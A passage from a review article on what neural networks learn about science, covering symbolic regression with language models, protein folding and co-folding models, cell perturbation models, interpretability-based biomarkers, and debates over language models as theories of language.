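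In this case the network learned an accurate force curve, and existing theory was used to choose which quantities to extract from it. The result is a correction to the theory of dusty plasmas, which other physicists can test because charge and screening length are defined independently of the model. The unequal forces may also explain other behaviour. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026) attributes the repeated melting of small particle clusters to forces of this kind.

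### Language models and remembered formulas

Language models offer another way to search for formulas. In LLM-SR, a language model writes a formula with blanks for the constants, a numerical method fills in the blanks, and the best attempts go into the next prompt. Because the language model was trained on a great deal of physics text, it can start from plausible forms instead of the random ones that genetic programming starts from.

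A language model's training data also contains the answers to many test problems. SRBench, a standard benchmark, includes formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which a language model could recall without analysing any data. LLM-SRBench (2025) guards against this with two kinds of problem. Its 111 "Transform" problems rewrite known formulas in unfamiliar forms, for example by solving for a different variable. Its 129 "Synth" problems add invented terms to known scientific models. The Synth problems are the stronger guard, because a model that has memorised the original formula could solve a Transform problem by doing the algebra.

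Scores also depend on what counts as a solution. *Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best methods in the benchmark's original tests recovered the exact formula for only a minority of problems. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as solved if the formula's predictions have an R² of at least 0.99. That test can be lenient, since the straight line through the five planets has an R² of 0.98 even though it gives Mercury a period of −1.2 years.

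Wang and colleagues made the test harder by moving the inputs outside the training range, by up to 128 times its width. If the training inputs ran from 1 to 5, the most distant test inputs would run from 513 to 517. The table shows the share of 99 SRBench formulas that several methods solved at that distance, with and without noise in the training data.

| Method | Time per formula | No noise | 1% noise |
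|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, long run | 14 minutes | 78% | 67% |
| AI Feynman | 7.5 hours | 69% | 33% |
| PySR, short run | 1.3 minutes | 62% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues' network | 11 seconds | 57% | 58% |

Their network is a transformer that takes data points and outputs a formula. They simplified the artificial formulas they trained it on, which made it less likely to add spurious constants. An older method of this kind, TPSR, solved 97% of the problems within the training range but only 38% at the greatest distance from it. Many of its formulas fit the data without capturing the underlying relationship.

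On the Transform problems, LLM-SR with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash extrapolated best, solving 61% at the greatest distance, compared with 50% for a long run of PySR. It took over two hours per formula, compared with 18 minutes for PySR, and the researchers ran it only once, without noise, because of the cost. More capable language models may do better. On the Synth problems, a long run of PySR solved 99% within the training range and 70% on the benchmark's out-of-distribution test. Fitting the data is therefore close to solved on these problems, but finding the right formula is not.

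Yang and colleagues instead use a language model to direct the older tools. Their system, KeplerAgent, first checks the data for properties such as symmetry, then selects the terms and operations for PySR or SINDy to use. If the system being studied behaves the same way after a rotation, for example, the search can ignore every equation that a rotation would change. KeplerAgent recovered exact equations more often than either the tools with standard settings or language models that guessed formulas directly.

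### Simulators written by language models

Many scientific models are too complicated to write as one formula. A model of a kidney or a nerve cell may be a program of several hundred lines, with equations for each process. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026) describes how Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl use AI to constrain, build and interpret such models. The company's AI for Science programme supports their work.

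In Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, the three and their co-authors describe a method called ModelSMC. It keeps a population of simulators, as genetic programming keeps a population of trees. A language model revises the code, and the method gives each program m a weight according to how probable it makes the observed data x:

p(x | m) = ∫ p(x | m, θ) p(θ) dθ

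The integral averages over all plausible values of the program's parameters θ, so a program gets little weight if it fits only at a few finely tuned values. This discourages needless flexibility, much as a penalty on nodes does. If one program gives the data a probability of 0.02 and another gives 0.06, their weights are 25% and 75%. The method then tends to copy programs with high weights and drop the rest.

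In one test, the researchers took a published model of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced the part for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. The data came from people on four diets, measured at only five times per diet. ModelSMC repeatedly produced feedback mechanisms close to the one the researchers had removed. With so little data, it must have relied heavily on the language model's knowledge of physiology. The language model's training data may even have included the original model, which was published in 2022.

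In another test, the researchers used ten recordings of real cells to look for what was missing from the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard account of how ions crossing a nerve cell's membrane produce electrical spikes. Programs with high weights usually added a slow potassium current, which better matched how firing slows during a long stimulus. Many also added a second current, but its type differed from program to program. The data therefore supported the slow current but did not establish what else the cell contains.

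ModelSMC didn't fit better than simpler methods. A version that revised a single program at a time had better median scores on the kidney, the nerve cell and a simulated epidemic. But keeping many programs lets researchers see which mechanisms the good ones share. If they had seen only the single best program, it would have included one particular second current, and they wouldn't have known that others did about as well.

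### Noise, hidden variables and rival formulas

Lou and colleagues describe the search for differential equations as ill-posed, meaning the data may not determine a unique answer. One cause is noise, which grows when a researcher calculates rates of change. Suppose a camera locates a falling ball to within 1 millimetre every 0.01 seconds. The speed is the difference between two positions divided by 0.01, so it may be off by 0.2 metres per second. The acceleration, as with the planets, is calculated from three positions. Here that means dividing by 0.01², so it may be off by 40 metres per second squared, four times the acceleration due to gravity. Some newer methods avoid this problem by integrating the equation over a stretch of time, so many of the errors cancel.

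Hidden variables cause a different kind of failure. In the epidemic model, the rate of new infections depends on both the infected fraction I and the susceptible fraction S. Suppose a health agency records only I. The infected fraction might be 5% and rising early in the epidemic, when S is large, and 5% and falling near the end, when S is small. No formula for dI/dt in terms of I alone can be right both times, however long the search runs. The agency could add earlier values of I to the formula, since they carry some information about S, but the result might hide the simple mechanism.

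Even with complete data, different equations can produce nearly the same behaviour throughout the period observed. More data of the same kind may not help, as with the pendulum at small angles. Researchers need a case where the equations predict different results. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system designed to look for such cases. A language model proposes mechanisms as runnable code, and the system estimates how probable each one is and chooses informative experiments. The system can distinguish only between mechanisms that the language model has proposed.

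### Is a formula a theory?

Kepler's third law in the form T = a^1.5 fits the planets almost perfectly, but it fails for Jupiter's moon Io. Io's average distance from Jupiter is 0.00282 AU, so the formula gives a period of 1.3 hours. The real period is 1.77 days, about 32 times as long. Newton's theory explains the difference. The period is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the mass of the body at the centre. The Sun is about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter, so Io's period should be √1,047, or about 32.4, times as long as the formula predicts.

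A search of the planetary data could not have found this, because all the planets orbit the same Sun and the table has no column for M. Somebody has to choose the variables before the search begins. Kepler started with records of where Mars appeared in the sky from a moving Earth, and had to decide to calculate its distance from the Sun. Xia and Zhang acknowledge that their method works within Newton's concepts, and suggest that automating the creation of concepts could matter more than finding new formulas.

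Their work on heat also shows how a formula can fit without adding anything. When a fluid is heated from below, the Nusselt number Nu measures how much heat crosses it compared with conduction alone, and the Rayleigh number Ra measures how strongly the heating drives the flow. Xia and Zhang report the rule

log(Nu × αΔT) = ⅓ log(Ra × (αΔT)³) − 1.2

where α is how much the fluid expands per degree and ΔT is the temperature difference. They describe αΔT as a previously overlooked quantity that reveals a deeper physical essence. But ⅓ log (αΔT)³ is just log αΔT, so the new quantity cancels, leaving the classical rule that Nu grows as the cube root of Ra. Putting the same factor on both sides can make the points on a graph look more like a straight line without improving any prediction of Nu.

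Physicists easily recognised the formulas for gravity with nested cosines as nonsense because they knew the right one. In a new field, a wrong formula may look reasonable. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* that searches can still return formulas that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless. They recommend constraints from outside the data, such as consistent units, conservation laws and known behaviour at extreme values. These constraints use existing theory to rule out some formulas that fit the data.

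A formula can also be useful without being a theory. Bartlett and colleagues describe formulas that approximate slow simulations, including one for how matter clusters in the universe that worked much better than approximations based on neural networks. The physics is in the simulation, and cosmologists use the formula to get the simulation's results quickly.

Detailed mechanisms don't guarantee meaning either. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. Every connection in the wiring diagram came from a real worm, but the researchers built the model as a warning and conclude that it reveals nothing about worms or flies.

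The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, an article on AI-written models of the brain, compares the problem to the discovery of elements by their light. In the 1860s astronomers saw lines in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element, and proposed two new elements, helium and coronium, to explain them. Chemists isolated helium on Earth in 1895. Around 1940 physicists showed that the coronium line came from iron that had lost 13 electrons in the heat of the Sun's outer atmosphere.

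## What have models of proteins, genomes and cells learned about biology?

Biology has few laws as compact as Newton's, so researchers can rarely check a neural network trained on biological data by searching its output for a known formula. Instead, they can alter its inputs and see whether its predictions change as chemistry requires, compare its predictions with those of a very simple rule, or look inside it for patterns that biologists recognise.

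### The shape of a protein and how it folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape very accurately. DeepMind (2021) reports that the model's average error was below 1 ångström (Å), about the width of a small atom, in the CASP14 assessment, which used structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public.

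AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. It starts by lining up the target sequence with related sequences from other organisms. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other, so the two positions vary together. Suppose that at both position 12 and position 47, half the sequences have lysine, which is positively charged, and half have glutamate, which is negatively charged. If the positions varied independently, a quarter of the sequences would have lysine at both. If lysine at one position instead always comes with glutamate at the other, the two residues probably touch. A program can detect this pattern by counting, without any knowledge of charge.

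A program can predict a protein's final shape without capturing how the chain folds into it. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared experimental data on folding with the partial structures that eight programs, including AlphaFold 2, computed on the way to their predictions. The data covered 90 proteins that fold in a single step and 80 that pass through intermediate stages (*Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*). The partial structures gave some indication of which proteins fold in which way, but a trivial classifier that used features such as chain length did better.

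AlphaFold's partial structures are steps in its calculation, and nobody trained the model to make them match the stages of folding. The result counts against treating AlphaFold as a theory of the folding process, but the model might still contain a theory of which shape is most stable.

### Did AlphaFold learn an energy function?

Anfinsen's dogma holds that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. We could therefore predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone if we could compute the energy of every possible shape. But there are too many shapes to do this. Even if each residue could take only three arrangements, a protein of 100 residues would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes.

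In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and uses evolutionary data mainly to find the right region to search. To test this, they withheld the related sequences that supply the evolutionary data. They gave AlphaFold a target sequence and a candidate structure, or decoy, with the decoy's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms hidden. They scored the decoy by multiplying two of AlphaFold's confidence measures by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output.

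They repeated this for thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-designed energy function. Although AlphaFold could identify good structures among the decoys, its own predictions without decoys or related sequences were poor, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

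Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that is at its best near the protein's natural shape. A network could rank decoys well by how closely they resemble typical proteins. A physical energy does more, because it also determines how much time a protein spends in each shape. If a protein is folded with probability p₁ and unfolded with probability p₂, the difference in free energy is

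ΔF = kT ln(p₁/p₂)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) compares such probabilities with experiments for Boltz-2, a newer network that predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. One test case was chignolin, an artificial protein of ten residues. Boltz-2 predicts its folded shape correctly but makes it far too stable. In experiments, chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, which makes ΔF about 0.2 kT. Only 0.0025% of the structures Boltz-2 produces are outside the folded state, which implies a ΔF of 10.6 kT.

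Other results look more like learned physics. In Src, a protein that switches between an inactive and an active shape, the parts that varied most across Boltz-2's predicted structures were mostly the ones that move during the switch. But Hasyim never found the active shape among those structures. He concludes that the network has both learned some physics and memorised structures.

Some proteins have two quite different stable folds, which makes memorisation easier to detect. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues generated more than 280,000 structures with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 but succeeded on only 35% of one set of such proteins. They traced some of the successes to structures in the training data. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026)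 found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 also had limited accuracy in predicting how far a single mutation deforms a protein, especially when the mutation had a strong effect.

### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered such pockets so that binding should weaken or fail. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which predict where a molecule sits in a protein. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, and ran physics-based simulations of each altered protein as a check.

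| Residues around ATP | Where the four networks put ATP | Time bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | In the pocket, 0.2–2.2 Å from its true position | 61% |
| All glycine, which has almost no side chain | Much the same position | 42% |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | Entirely in the pocket for two networks, near it for the others | 0% |
| Replaced by residues with opposite properties | Still in the pocket | 0% |

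The glycine result is weak evidence against the networks, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation as well. The other two alterations are better tests, and atoms overlapped in some of the predicted structures. Memorising one complex can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four networks also kept a drug in place through all three alterations of MEK1, even though that complex was not in their training data.

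Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its more confident predictions, it put the molecule within 2 Å of its true position in 78% of the unaltered proteins, and it still put the molecule there in 42–52% of them after the alterations. The researchers suggest that AlphaFold relies too heavily on related proteins. Changing 11 residues hardly affects which relatives a database search returns, so much of the network's input stays the same.

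The researchers also changed the molecules that bind to the proteins. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged end with groups carrying a charge of +3, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of its positively charged pocket, while the other two models barely moved it. When they added one methyl group to glucose, Chai-1 placed it outside its pocket. They count this placement as the expected response, but in their simulation the methylated glucose stayed bound 81% of the time.

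These tests are somewhat harsh, because the networks learned from complexes in which the molecule does bind, and they have to place it somewhere. On more ordinary cases the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four networks on 2,600 complexes and found them more accurate on those resembling their training data. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that three networks put 90–92% of molecules in the right part of the enzyme Mac1, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program, even though the molecules differed from those in the networks' training data. Finding the right part of a pocket is easier than predicting the exact contacts, but it is often what a chemist needs first.

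### Changing the charge inside a network

The altered pockets show how networks respond to changes in their input. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) instead changed the internal representations of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They calculated a "charge direction" by subtracting the average representation of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones. In proteins with two neighbouring helices, they added this direction to the representations of one helix and subtracted it from those of the other, without changing the amino acid sequence.

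In all three networks, this could turn the helices into a hairpin, which is two strands side by side, held together partly by opposite charges. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å further apart in ESMFold. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects. The networks therefore use charge with the correct sign, but neither Boltz-2's results on chignolin nor the ATP tests suggest that they get the size of such forces right.

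### Language models of proteins and genomes

ESMFold builds on ESM-2, a language model trained only on protein sequences, to predict hidden residues from the visible ones. To find which positions such a model has linked, researchers can change one residue and record how the model's predictions change at every other position. In the earlier example, replacing lysine with glutamate at position 12 should make lysine more probable at position 47. Repeating this at every position gives a map of linked pairs, which they can compare with the contacts in a solved structure.

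Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, report that protein language models recover contacts between amino acids. The models also group amino acids by charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being given labels for these properties. Cai and colleagues also hold that these models don't represent the forces that drive folding. Recovering contacts doesn't settle whether they do, since counting which amino acids vary together could be enough to find the contacts.

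The same models can score mutations. If a model gives the original residue a probability of 0.6 and the mutant 0.006, the score is ln(0.006/0.6), or about −4.6, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Researchers check the scores against experiments that measure how well many mutant proteins work. On ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 such experiments, the scores of models trained without labels agreed moderately with the measurements, and larger protein language models were not consistently better. One reason may be that the scores partly reflect which branches of life biologists have sequenced most. A residue can get a low probability because it is harmful or because few of the organisms that have it are in the database.

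Models of DNA have a harder task, because much of a genome controls when and where cells use their genes. Enformer, which predicts this activity from the DNA sequence, does well across the genome. Yet Cai and colleagues cite studies in which it explained little of the difference in gene activity between people, and often got the direction of the difference wrong. A 2026 preprint found the same problem in the newer AlphaGenome. Two genes in one genome differ in thousands of places, whereas two people's copies of the same gene may differ by a single letter, so comparing people is a closer test of whether a model has captured what each letter does.

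Adding a genome model can also appear to help when the model's information makes no difference. BioReason combines a general language model with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from many species. The language model alone correctly classified genetic variants as harmful or harmless 49% of the time, and adding Evo 2 raised this to 80%. But when other researchers scrambled the biological input, BioReason was just as accurate. So the gain may have come from something other than what Evo 2 encodes about DNA.

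### Readable features

Individual numbers in a network's representation rarely have a clear meaning, since each may reflect several properties at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the representation as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. If h is the list of numbers for one residue, the autoencoder computes a longer list of features f and a matrix D so as to minimise

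‖h − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where no feature can be negative. The first term measures how much information the rewriting loses. The second penalises active features, as symbolic regression penalises long formulas. If the method works, a single feature might be active only where two parts of a protein chain are chemically linked.

Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a property beforehand. This matters for proteins because existing labels cover so little. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns held only about 350 in 2025.

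People still have to work out what each feature means, usually by comparing the places where it is active with known sites in proteins. In protein language models such as ESM-2, researchers have found features for the sites where enzymes catalyze reactions, for disulfide bonds and for zinc fingers (small folds that hold a zinc atom). *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applied the method to the part of ESMFold that turns sequences into structures. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers checked the labels against data they had withheld from it. As with a probe, a correct label doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

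Feature 19746 in Evo 2 seemed to mark prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680. The feature carries information about prophages, but labeling it "prophage" overstates how closely it tracks them.

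### Cell models against simple arithmetic

Cell models are built to predict how a cell responds to changes in its genes. Most are trained on records of which genes are active in millions of single cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other neural networks. The data came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on all the single-gene changes and half the pairs, then tested on the other half.

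The researchers compared them with a sum. If y₀ is the activity of some gene in an untreated cell, and y_A and y_B are its activity after raising genes A and B separately, the prediction for both together is

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after the first change and 5.5 after the second, the prediction is 6.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

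The sum of two changes' separate effects can't predict interactions, which occur when the combined effect is larger or smaller than that sum. A model that had learned how genes affect one another should predict interactions well. The study found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the untreated cell.

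In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that were left unchanged in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that used the average result in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on gene changes in another type of cell, while training it on data from untreated cells helped little.

That contrast suggests the large models were missing data from experiments that switch genes on or off. Suppose gene C switches on both A and B. In untreated cells, A and B are active together, so a network will learn to predict one from the other. But switching off A would leave B unchanged. One such experiment can rule out the alternative, that A switches on B, more surely than any number of untreated cells can.

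Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines and mostly from cancers, and three of the foundation models were not designed for the task. Other groups had similar results, though. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple method beat the leading networks, and *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

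The main reply is that common measures give a high score to a model that always predicts the average response, because many gene changes affect the cell in similar ways, perhaps by putting it under stress. Cai and colleagues describe work that instead scored each model on a scale from an uninformative average to a positive control, much as Garg placed probes between a floor and a ceiling. On that scale, several neural networks beat the simple baselines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, judges that "the jury is still out". Also in 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models Across Four Datasets* reported another success for simple methods, on the related problem of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

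### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

A network may be a poor theory and still lead people to a good hypothesis. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network from the company Prima Mente, detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers looked for the basis of the network's predictions. They expected it to be methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

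Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the network. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the network's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. Scientists already used fragment length in cancer-detection research but had not studied it systematically in Alzheimer's disease.

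To test the idea without the network, the researchers built a simple statistical classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. They chose these from 2,478 candidates using data on 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. On 25 people from a separate study, the classifier scored 0.78, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person 78% of the time. A classifier that used methylation scored 0.55, close to guessing. The fragment classifier scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, so it wasn't simply detecting any damage to the brain.

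The test included only 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the main result is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95. The interval for methylation runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so the advantage over methylation is also uncertain. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. Larger trials were under way at publication. People can state and test the hypothesis without Pleiades, and so far one small test supports it.

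Other findings are at different stages of testing. Cai and colleagues report that researchers used Geneformer to simulate deleting genes, and that laboratory experiments supported the possible treatment targets they found for a heart muscle disease. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that features from a protein model matched residues known to help small antibodies withstand heat, and also pointed to residues that nobody had linked to stability. Biologists could test the newly identified residues by mutating them and measuring the temperature at which the antibody unfolds.

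### Should biology expect a short theory?

Anfinsen's principle and the core of natural selection can each be stated in a sentence. But neither alone is enough to work out the shape of a particular protein, which also depends on a sequence that evolution happened to produce.

The genetic code is a different kind of theory, a table that assigns each of 64 three-letter DNA words to an amino acid or a stop signal. Nobody has a formula that generates the whole table, yet biologists can state it, use it to predict the protein that a gene makes, and test the prediction. Much of biology may be like this, with a few general principles and long lists of mechanisms that hold under particular conditions. If so, learning many local patterns doesn't make a network a worse theory of a cell, though it would make it a worse theory of Othello, which has short rules.

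A long list still needs justification, because a network can also memorise one. Each entry should hold in cases beyond those used to find it, and Evo 2's prophage feature did so in only some genomes. The list should also get shorter as understanding improves. In the gene-pair experiment, adding the separate effects was adequate for about 96% of the combinations, partly because many genes barely respond to anything. The remaining 4% are exceptions, and a theory of the cell would explain why those genes are among them.

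## Is a language model a theory of language or of the mind?

Linguists have had detailed theories of grammar since the 1950s, whereas biologists have no finished theory of the cell to compare a network with. Some researchers now argue that a language model is a better theory than any of those theories of grammar.

Language models learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argues that these models are theories of language. He is criticizing generative linguistics, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. Chomsky holds that children learn a language quickly from limited evidence because they have an innate Universal Grammar, which restricts the grammars they consider.

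### Piantadosi's argument

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A language model is a precise, working account of a language. It gives a probability to every continuation of a sentence, so people can test it.
2. Training compares theories, because each setting of the parameters is a different theory and the data pick out the best one.
3. The trained model captures grammar better than any rival. On SyntaxGym, a set of tests based on constructions that linguists study, a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%, and nobody seems to have entered a generative grammar.
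4. Engineers built in none of the innate principles that generative linguists had called necessary.
5. Learners therefore don't need those principles, and the models are better theories than the ones that rely on them.

Piantadosi illustrates step 2 with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with its square. She can write

F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

and fit α to her measurements. If the force is 1 at r = 1 and 0.25 at r = 2, α must be 0 and the inverse-square law wins. Piantadosi thinks a network does the same with billions of parameters. The result may be hard to read, he grants, but "the theory is certainly in there".

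Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the physicist had written down both laws before she fitted anything, and used the fitting to choose between them. They instead compare language models to networks that predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, a problem with no general formula. No physicist treats such a network as a rival to Newton's theory. The orbit transformer described earlier supports this reply, since its accurate predictions haven't led anyone to the full law of gravitation.

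Chomsky objects that language models are too flexible. He compares them to a physicist's theory consisting only of "Anything goes", which would accommodate every law of nature along with everything impossible. Piantadosi answers that a trained model performs one specific computation, so it no longer allows everything. He adds that flexible learners differ in how well they predict text. A three-layer network, for example, does it badly, even though it can in principle approximate any computable function.

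A model trained on English is a candidate account of English. This is easy to confuse with a candidate account of how anyone learns a language, which would be the untrained network together with its learning rule. Universal Grammar is mainly an alternative to the second account, so a model's fluent English doesn't refute it unless the network learned in conditions like a child's.

The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that language models ignore basic distinctions, as Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) note in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. One is between what speakers know and how well they use that knowledge. "The key the man the police followed dropped was fake" is grammatical, but most readers stumble over it. They can work it out with time, so linguists attribute the difficulty to limited memory. Another distinction is between grammatical and likely sentences. A language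 model's basic output is a probability, and a low probability could result from bad grammar or an unusual topic.

Testers partly avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ only in their grammar, such as "ideas sleep" and "ideas sleeps". Models have also become better at answering explicit questions about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a puzzle that critics had used against earlier models. The puzzle is about a sentence made entirely from forms of the invented word "glart". Claude gave the intended answer and pointed out an ambiguity in the question. Futrell and Mahowald caution that a model may answer such questions with a different mechanism from the one it uses to write ordinary text.

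### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears no more than about ten million words a year. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from 300 billion words and word pieces, roughly 10,000 times what a three-year-old has heard. Yet by age three or four, English-speaking children have learned grammatical agreement and many of the main sentence patterns.

Piantadosi accepts that the amount of text the models need is probably their most important limitation as accounts of how children learn. But he cites work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words encoded most features of syntax, which suggests that the remaining text mainly teaches facts about the world. He predicts that small changes to the networks would let them learn from about as much language as a child receives.

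Kodner and colleagues doubt the tests behind such results. BLiMP, a widely used test set, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Some pairs are meant to test whether a model can match a verb to a distant subject. Kodner and colleagues found that the subject was right next to the verb in two-thirds of these pairs. In the rest, a model could get every answer right by matching the verb to the leftmost noun. That rule works for "The sister of the boys sings" but fails for "In the photographs the boy sings".

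English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on clauses. Networks without a built-in grammar can therefore learn the right rule from limited examples, but the result depends on how they learn.

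A theory of how children learn language should predict their errors as well as their eventual success. Kodner and colleagues report that children use a regular ending where they shouldn't, as in "feeled", in 5–10% of cases. Children learning English make the opposite mistake, such as using "wang" as the past tense of "wing", in only about 0.2% of cases. Neural networks have repeatedly failed to reproduce this asymmetry, even after becoming much more accurate.

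### Languages that no human speaks

Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. If so, the models can't explain why human languages have the forms they do. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about learning by altering English text and training small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version. The text came from BabyLM, a collection meant to approximate a child's experience of language. The table shows some of the alterations, applied to "She feeds the two hungry cats".

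| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | hungry She cats two the feeds |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | the cats She hungry feeds two |
| Even-odd | Every other word first, then the rest | She the hungry feeds two cats |
| Partial reversal | Words after a marker, R, run backwards | She feeds the R cats hungry two |
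| Word hop | The verb's ending comes four words late | She feed the two hungry cats -s |

They measured learning by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a network is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. They trained five networks on each language and tested them on 10,000 sentences. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the fixed shuffles. It was only slightly higher for the reversed and hopping languages than for comparable English.

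Kallini and colleagues tested the hopping languages more closely by measuring the probability each network gave to the verb's ending in the right place. Networks learned to predict the ending four words late, but gave it a lower probability than networks trained on the natural position did. The researchers then replaced the internal representation of a singular subject with that of a plural one, and the predicted ending changed to match. The networks therefore used the subject's number to predict the ending, in much the same way in all three languages.

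Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that these results favour Chomsky. The random shuffle has no word order to learn, and the fixed shuffle amounts to a different random language for each sentence length, so any learner should find both hard. Bowers and Mitchell think the important result is that networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the original study, reply that every altered language was harder than English.

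Each reversed sentence is exactly as common as its original, so a perfect learner would predict reversed English just as well as it predicts English. The same is true of every reordering that follows a fixed, reversible rule. If a network learns one of these less well, the cause is its inductive bias. The random shuffle can put ten different words in more than 3.6 million equally likely orders, and no learner could predict which. So only comparisons with the rule-based languages can show whether networks learn human languages more easily.

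Ziv and colleagues also used GPT-2 but extended the test to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. All their alterations followed rules. The network learned the real language more easily than the impossible version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about the number expected by chance. With full reversal, it learned the impossible version more easily in seven of the nine languages. With a local shuffle that swapped neighbouring words, it learned the real language more easily in eight of the nine.

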